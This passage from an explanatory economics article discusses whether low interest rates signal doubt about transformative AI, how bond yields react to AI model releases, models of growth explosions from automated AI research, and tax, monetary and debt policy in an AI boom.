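The argument persuaded Benzell, partly because it defines transformative AI strictly, but Fradkin remained unconvinced. That definition also narrows the claim, since low rates are compatible with a great deal of disruption to work.

Precautionary saving could also keep rates low. People who might get rich from AI, but might also lose their livelihoods, could save more to be safe. If growth is uncertain, the interest-rate formula gains a term:

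r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²·Var(g)

If γ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is ten percentage points, uncertainty lowers the real interest rate by two points. An increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise the rate by 56 points, so uncertainty of this size could offset the effect of a moderate acceleration but not of one that large. Chow and his co-authors accept that rates could fall if AI made the future risky enough.

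The effect on real interest rates also depends on who benefits from AI. If only a few people in Silicon Valley expect to get rich, everyone else still has reason to save. Halperin, Chow and Mazlish reply that wealthier investors have more influence on prices, so the few who gain would eventually dominate the bond market. Growth of 30% would also be hard to achieve without spreading some of the benefits.

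The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which that reply fails. As summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains may go to owners of risky assets, while those whose saving sets the price of safe bonds lose income. They also describe a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from AI go to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they have, and the resulting savings glut pushes rates down. Growth of 11% is well short of 30% but would still be extraordinary, so Maresca's result is a serious problem for reading low yields as doubt about AI.

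Maresca (2025) had earlier found the opposite in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, a household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households race to accumulate wealth beforehand and accept lower productive returns on their capital to do so. Interest rates nevertheless rise substantially before transformative AI exists. The two models make different assumptions about how AI redistributes income, and comparing them suggests that this redistribution matters as much as the growth rate.

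Another objection concerns growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" is not a single thing. The 2023 paper acknowledges a related problem, which it credits to Philip Trammell. Consumption smoothing depends on an extra dollar being worth less to people when they are richer. But if AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar may be worth as much in that richer future as it is now. People would then have no reason to save less, and the boom would leave interest rates unchanged. Halperin hopes for big biomedical advances and "all sorts of new consumer goods", so this possibility is not remote. The problem does not affect the argument about extinction.

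People may not run down their savings before a catastrophe, though. A losing card player often plays as if the right card will come, because the choice matters only if it does. Someone who fears extinction could likewise plan for the future in which humanity survives. The formula partly accounts for this, since a saver who sees a 2% yearly risk still puts nearly all the weight on surviving. Rates rise even if people save only a little less. It is still unclear whether they do so for a risk that everyone shares, because the evidence from Malawi and Huntington's disease concerns risks to individuals.

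### What happens when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi looked directly for a reaction to AI news in a paper they first circulated in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. They tracked US bond yields around 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, although the simple version of Halperin's argument implies that faster progress should raise them.

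To separate good news about AI progress from disappointments, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases where the forecast date moved earlier, with no significant change around the other 13. The pattern holds after controlling for economic news and stock-market volatility, but there are so few releases that leaving out certain groups of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

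In the standard model, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth, see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome or are less certain about the future. Andrews and Farboodi find that uncertainty explains little of the fall, so the average release would have to lower either expected annual growth by 0.049 points or the yearly chance of extinction or a post-scarcity society by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. Because these numbers seem so large, Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, including Maresca's and Caballero's.

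They test whether changing fears of extinction alone could explain the movements in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for longer-term bonds, which suggests that something else also affected prices.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) offers a more optimistic explanation, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, investors should also pay less to insure against a US default when AI news is good, but Andrews and Farboodi find no clear pattern of that kind.

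A further complication, from Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), is that yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One might expect this if investors care about who will capture the gains from AI, since open models are likely to spread them more widely.

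## Automated AI research, growth forecasts and policy

Low interest rates suggest that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but they can't show whether such growth is possible. Halperin has worked on that question with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, Thomas Houlden of the London School of Economics, and Korinek. Their starting point was Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that automating AI research would be enough to set off intense feedback loops, because the automated researchers could then work out how to automate everything else.

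Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) gave a first version of their answer in slides titled *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) followed in May with a working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Growth is explosive when its percentage rate keeps rising, so growth of 3%, then 4%, then 6% might be explosive, while a steady 3% a year is not.

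The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that one would follow from a machine better than people at everything, because it would also be better at designing machines. Halperin objects that an explosion need not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and a machine may run out of easy improvements faster than it gains ability.

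### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Economists say research has diminishing returns when it takes more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. Halperin measures this by dividing the growth rate of the number of researchers by the growth rate of the productivity they achieve. Computer hardware has improved by about 40% a year since the 1960s, but the number of people working on it has had to grow by about 8% a year to sustain that pace, which gives 8/40, or 0.2. If a constant number of researchers could have sustained it indefinitely, the figure would be zero.

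Across the economy, the number of researchers has grown by about 4% a year and productivity by about 1.5%, a ratio of roughly 3. For software, the ratio is about 1. The last column of the table shows how much research effort it takes to keep progress at the same percentage rate after productivity doubles.

| Sector | Diminishing returns | Research effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
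| Software | 1 | 2 times as much |
| Whole economy | 3 | 8 times as much |

If AI does all the research on software using a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. The table's figure of 1 for software means that this is exactly the increase needed to keep software improving at the same rate. Progress would speed up if the figure were a little below 1 and fade if it were a little above.

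The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion. Those in the 2025 slides work out to about 1.2 for Stockfish, a chess program, and 0.8 for other software. On this evidence, automating software research alone could lead to an explosion or fall just short of one.

### When the feedback becomes explosive

AI software and hardware also improve each other. OpenAI trains its models on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia increasingly uses AI to design better ones. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to help design its own chips. In the model, the amount of AI labor is the quality of the software times the number of chips times the calculations each chip can do, so an advance in either software or hardware gives both fields more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more chips and more research, which raise output further.

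Two feedback loops can together cause explosive growth even if each is too weak to cause it alone. Suppose a 1% advance in either field raises the output of new ideas by 0.8% in that field and by 0.3% in the other. If both fields advance by 1%, each produces 1.1% more new ideas. The output of new ideas is growing faster than the technology they add to, so the growth rate of technology rises. The 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, and growth explodes when this eigenvalue is above 1.

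For the full model, Davidson and colleagues reduced this test in 2025 to a single line, after assuming for simplicity that equipment wears out completely each period:

f_Y · α/(1−β) + f_S · r_S + f_h · r_h + f_A · r_A/(1−β) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has automated: in producing goods and services (Y), in software research (S), in research on hardware quality (h) and in all other research (A). Each r is 1 divided by the diminishing-returns figure, so a high r means that ideas are still easy to find. Labor's share of income is α and capital's is β. With the team's estimates, the condition becomes roughly

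f_Y + f_S + 5f_h + 0.5f_A > 1

If AI has automated nothing, the left side is zero. If AI produces every good and service but does no research, the left side is exactly 1. Growth is then on the boundary, and any further source of progress makes it explosive. Automating a fifth of hardware research would also reach the boundary. If AI automated the same share of tasks everywhere, that share would need to be just over 13% to reach the boundary.

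That number is surprisingly low, and two-thirds of it comes from hardware. Fradkin criticized this estimate in the podcast interview with him and Benzell. He argued that hardware researchers had help producing Moore's law from people elsewhere who wrote design software or made other products that improved chips. Manufacturers also learned to produce at a larger scale. Dividing all of the progress by the growth in hardware researchers therefore makes each of them look too productive, which is a problem for a paper about how sectors help each other.

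Halperin agreed completely. He said that counting the spillovers would show stronger diminishing returns and make a singularity less likely, and called this "basically the next paper" he and his co-authors should write.

### A singularity within six years

The main simulation in the 2026 paper assumes that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. When calibrated to trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity, a date at which the growth rate becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result is best read as a sign of very fast acceleration.

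With the 2025 estimates, this scenario scores about 1.33, above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. Software research contributes 1 and hardware research 0.25. Raising the hardware figure from 0.2 to 1 to reflect Fradkin's objection would lower the score to about 1.13, and growth would still be explosive. If software also behaved like the chess program, the score would be 0.95, and growth would not be explosive. These are only illustrations, but they suggest that the result depends more on software than on the hardware estimate that Fradkin criticised.

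Korinek told Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that full automation of AI research might bring "a really significant growth explosion within as little as three years". That is sooner than in the six-year simulation, but he may have been assuming more automation, since the simulation automates only 5% of hardware research.

Halperin does not treat such numbers as forecasts. He describes macroeconomic models as "mathematically formalized fables", useful for checking that a story is consistent. When Benzell asked how estimates from today's economy could apply during an explosion, Halperin said he had no reason to think they would stay the same through "10 orders of magnitude of growth". He puts more trust in the broader lessons that automation and spillovers can offset diminishing returns, and that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly in hardware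 and software than elsewhere. He considers automation more important than spillovers over time, because automation keeps increasing while the links between sectors change little.

Bottlenecks are the other common reason to doubt an explosion. Fast progress in software may not help much if the economy also needs physical work that AI can't do. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that the version of the paper they were discussing left this problem out entirely, and he gave a 5–10% chance that bottlenecks would not matter.

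Under the formula in the 2025 slides, if AI does half of all tasks and becomes 10,000 times as productive, the workforce as a whole becomes 100 times as productive. But if the two halves were harder to substitute for each other, the human half would soon limit the overall gain. Under one standard alternative formula, total productivity could never more than double, however good the AI became.

In the May 2026 version, Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the alternative formula, the limit rises from two to 10 once AI does 90% of tasks, and to 100 once it does 99%, so growth can keep accelerating as AI takes over the remaining human tasks. This answers the objection in principle, but whether it does in practice depends on how quickly AI can take over the last tasks, many of which are physical.

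### Halperin's timelines and other growth forecasts

Halperin also told Benzell and Fradkin when he expects transformative AI. In the interview, recorded between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, he gave a 10–15% chance that things would get "really crazy" before 2030, a 50–80% chance that transformative AI would arrive between 2035 and 2050, and perhaps a 10–20% chance that it would arrive much later or never. He said the paper on automated research was partly about the early scenario. He bases his view more on the literature about AI than on interest rates.

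One of his main reasons for expecting a later date was the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it can complete with 50% reliability. This had been doubling about every seven months. Halperin cited a projection by Parker Whitfill and co-authors that growth in computing power would slow around 2030, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending once it reaches about $1 trillion a year. Under this projection, AI would manage month-long tasks by 2033 and year-long tasks by 2039. Halperin added about six years because METR's tasks are unlike most work, and a few more because employers need better than 50% reliability, which brought his estimate to the late 2040s.

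METR has since reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, AI would handle tasks that take a working month in the second half of 2027 and a working year about a year later, before the slowdown in Halperin's projection had begun. The six extra doublings he allowed for unrepresentative tasks would take less than two years instead of six. His own reasoning would then lead to a date in the early 2030s.

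The pace may not last, and a forecast of when AI will complete long software tasks isn't enough to predict when growth will reach 30%. Fradkin thought during the interview that METR's figures already understated what AI could do, but he added that they are of little use for judging progress in robotics. The argument that 30% growth will arrive in the 2040s now has to rely much more on bottlenecks than on the time-horizon trend.

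Halperin expressed a view to Beckworth in March 2026, before METR's report, that was similar to the one he had given on the podcast. He thought a surge like the dot-com boom of the late 1990s was entirely plausible, with AI companies making a lot of money but growth staying far below 30% for at least five years. He added that "maybe 20 years down the line, things change."

A forecasting survey by Halperin and 14 coauthors points to much smaller effects. The median forecast was for growth of 2.5% a year, or 3.5% if AI progresses rapidly. Since the second figure already assumes rapid progress, the typical forecaster must expect something other than the technology to hold back growth. An extra percentage point of growth a year would still raise living standards a great deal over a generation.

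### What to tax

If AI does most of the work, governments will need to tax something other than wages. Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in an essay that governments should tax capital, to share the gains and to stop the owners of capital from becoming too powerful. Halperin replied on Twitter that other taxes should come first, but noted that he is not a public finance economist.

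His first alternative is a tax on consumption. He cited Korinek and Lockwood, who found that consumption taxes are still better than capital taxes in an economy where capital does all the production, provided the consumption taxes can raise enough money. The usual intuition is that a tax on savings is a tax on future consumption that gets heavier the longer people wait to spend.

Suppose savings earn 5% a year and the government takes 30% of the return. Someone who spends the money after one year can buy 1.4% less than without the tax, and someone who waits 30 years can buy 35% less. If savings earned 30% a year, as they might in a transformative boom, the same tax would reduce what the 30-year saver could buy by 88%. Halperin sees no good reason to tax people so much more for spending later.

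This is a strong argument about fairness between savers and spenders, but it doesn't address the worry about power. An owner who never spends a fortune pays no consumption tax on it and can still use it to influence companies and politics.

Halperin's other alternatives are taxes on pollution and on unimproved land or natural resources. A pollution tax can make the economy more efficient by discouraging harm. A tax on unimproved land does little damage because nobody can respond by producing less land, and Halperin thinks there is arguably no moral reason for people to keep a windfall from oil that happens to be under their house. He favours both taxes today, but thinks the tax on land and resources would become more important with advanced AI. If machines make labor and capital abundant, natural resources may be the main thing that remains scarce, and their owners would collect more of the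 economy's income.

Trammell replied that this might not happen fast enough. It is unclear how quickly natural resources' share of income would rise, and governments could need the money long before it does. Halperin called this a very good point and said he would like to see someone answer it convincingly. He also wants an estimate of whether taxes on pollution and land could pay for the US government. Without one, his ranking of taxes is a sensible order in which to try them, but it doesn't show that governments could do without taxing capital.

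He is less specific about how to spend the money. He told Beckworth that a universal basic income "wouldn't be a crazy idea", but he has no clear picture of the best policy and is surprised that so few people are working on one.

### Central banks and an AI boom

Halperin does not think central banks can solve the distribution problem. Their job during an AI boom would be to avoid making things worse. Faster growth would raise the natural rate of interest, the real rate consistent with stable inflation and full employment. Inflation would rise if a central bank failed to notice and kept its own rate too low, and people would lose their jobs unnecessarily if it raised the rate too far.

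Beckworth asked about a viral essay from February 2026 by the research firm Citrini, which imagined AI replacing office workers until nobody had enough income to buy what companies produced. Halperin was not convinced that the scenario was coherent, because the income from all that production has to go to someone. But he also mentioned it as an example of what could happen if a central bank kept interest rates too high, so he does allow that a policy mistake could cause a shortage of spending.

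Nominal GDP targeting would require steep deflation during an explosion in economic growth. If a central bank held the growth of total spending at 4% a year while real output grew by 30%, prices would have to fall by 20% a year, but the nominal interest rate could still be ordinary. In a comment on the EA Forum, Halperin pointed out that a 5% nominal rate with 25% deflation would still mean a real rate of about 30%, so monetary policy would not hide the signal used in his interest-rate paper.

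His menu-cost research doesn't clearly support such deflation, because it implies that prices should stay stable when every firm becomes more productive at once. AI could also weaken the case for nominal GDP targeting by making prices cheaper to change, for instance through electronic shelf labels or software agents that shop for people. Beckworth doubts this would remove every reason for the policy, since people would probably still sign debt contracts for fixed sums of money.

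Halperin planned to address these questions in a paper, "Optimal Monetary Policy for the Singularity", which he hoped to release in the summer of 2026. No public version seems to have appeared by early December. In the same forum comment, he told the writer of a 2011 blog post on the subject that it had been in his head for more than a decade.

### Public debt at home and abroad

Faster growth would make existing government debt easier to repay. Halperin put US debt at roughly 90% of GDP. If growth jumped from 2% to 10% a year while the interest rate on the debt stayed at 2%, and taxes covered all other spending, debt would fall to about 57% of GDP in six years. But the average US government bond lasts about six years, so the government would soon have to borrow again at higher rates.

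After that, the outcome depends on whether interest rates rise by more or less than growth, which depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. If the elasticity is 1, Halperin's rough benchmark, interest rates and growth rise equally, and new debt is no easier or harder to carry than before. He told Beckworth that the best estimates are below 1, and gave 0.7 as the figure from his own paper. At 0.7, the real interest rate in the example would rise to about 13%, and the debt ratio would grow by 3% a year even with the rest of the budget balanced.

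The estimates in the 2023 version of that paper imply that interest rates rise by about half a percentage point, on average, per point of growth, which would instead make the debt easier to carry. A later version may contain the 0.7, but it would still matter whether that figure is the elasticity or the rise in rates, because one is the inverse of the other. Halperin's advice that the US should not count on AI to solve its debt problem holds in either case.

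The danger may be greater for poorer countries. A household robot is less attractive where human labor is cheap, so AI could raise growth much more in the United States than in emerging economies. Because investors move money across borders, higher US interest rates would push up rates elsewhere. Governments that gained little from AI would then pay more to borrow without the extra tax revenue. Halperin compares this to the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates to bring down US inflation and contributed to debt crises in Latin America.
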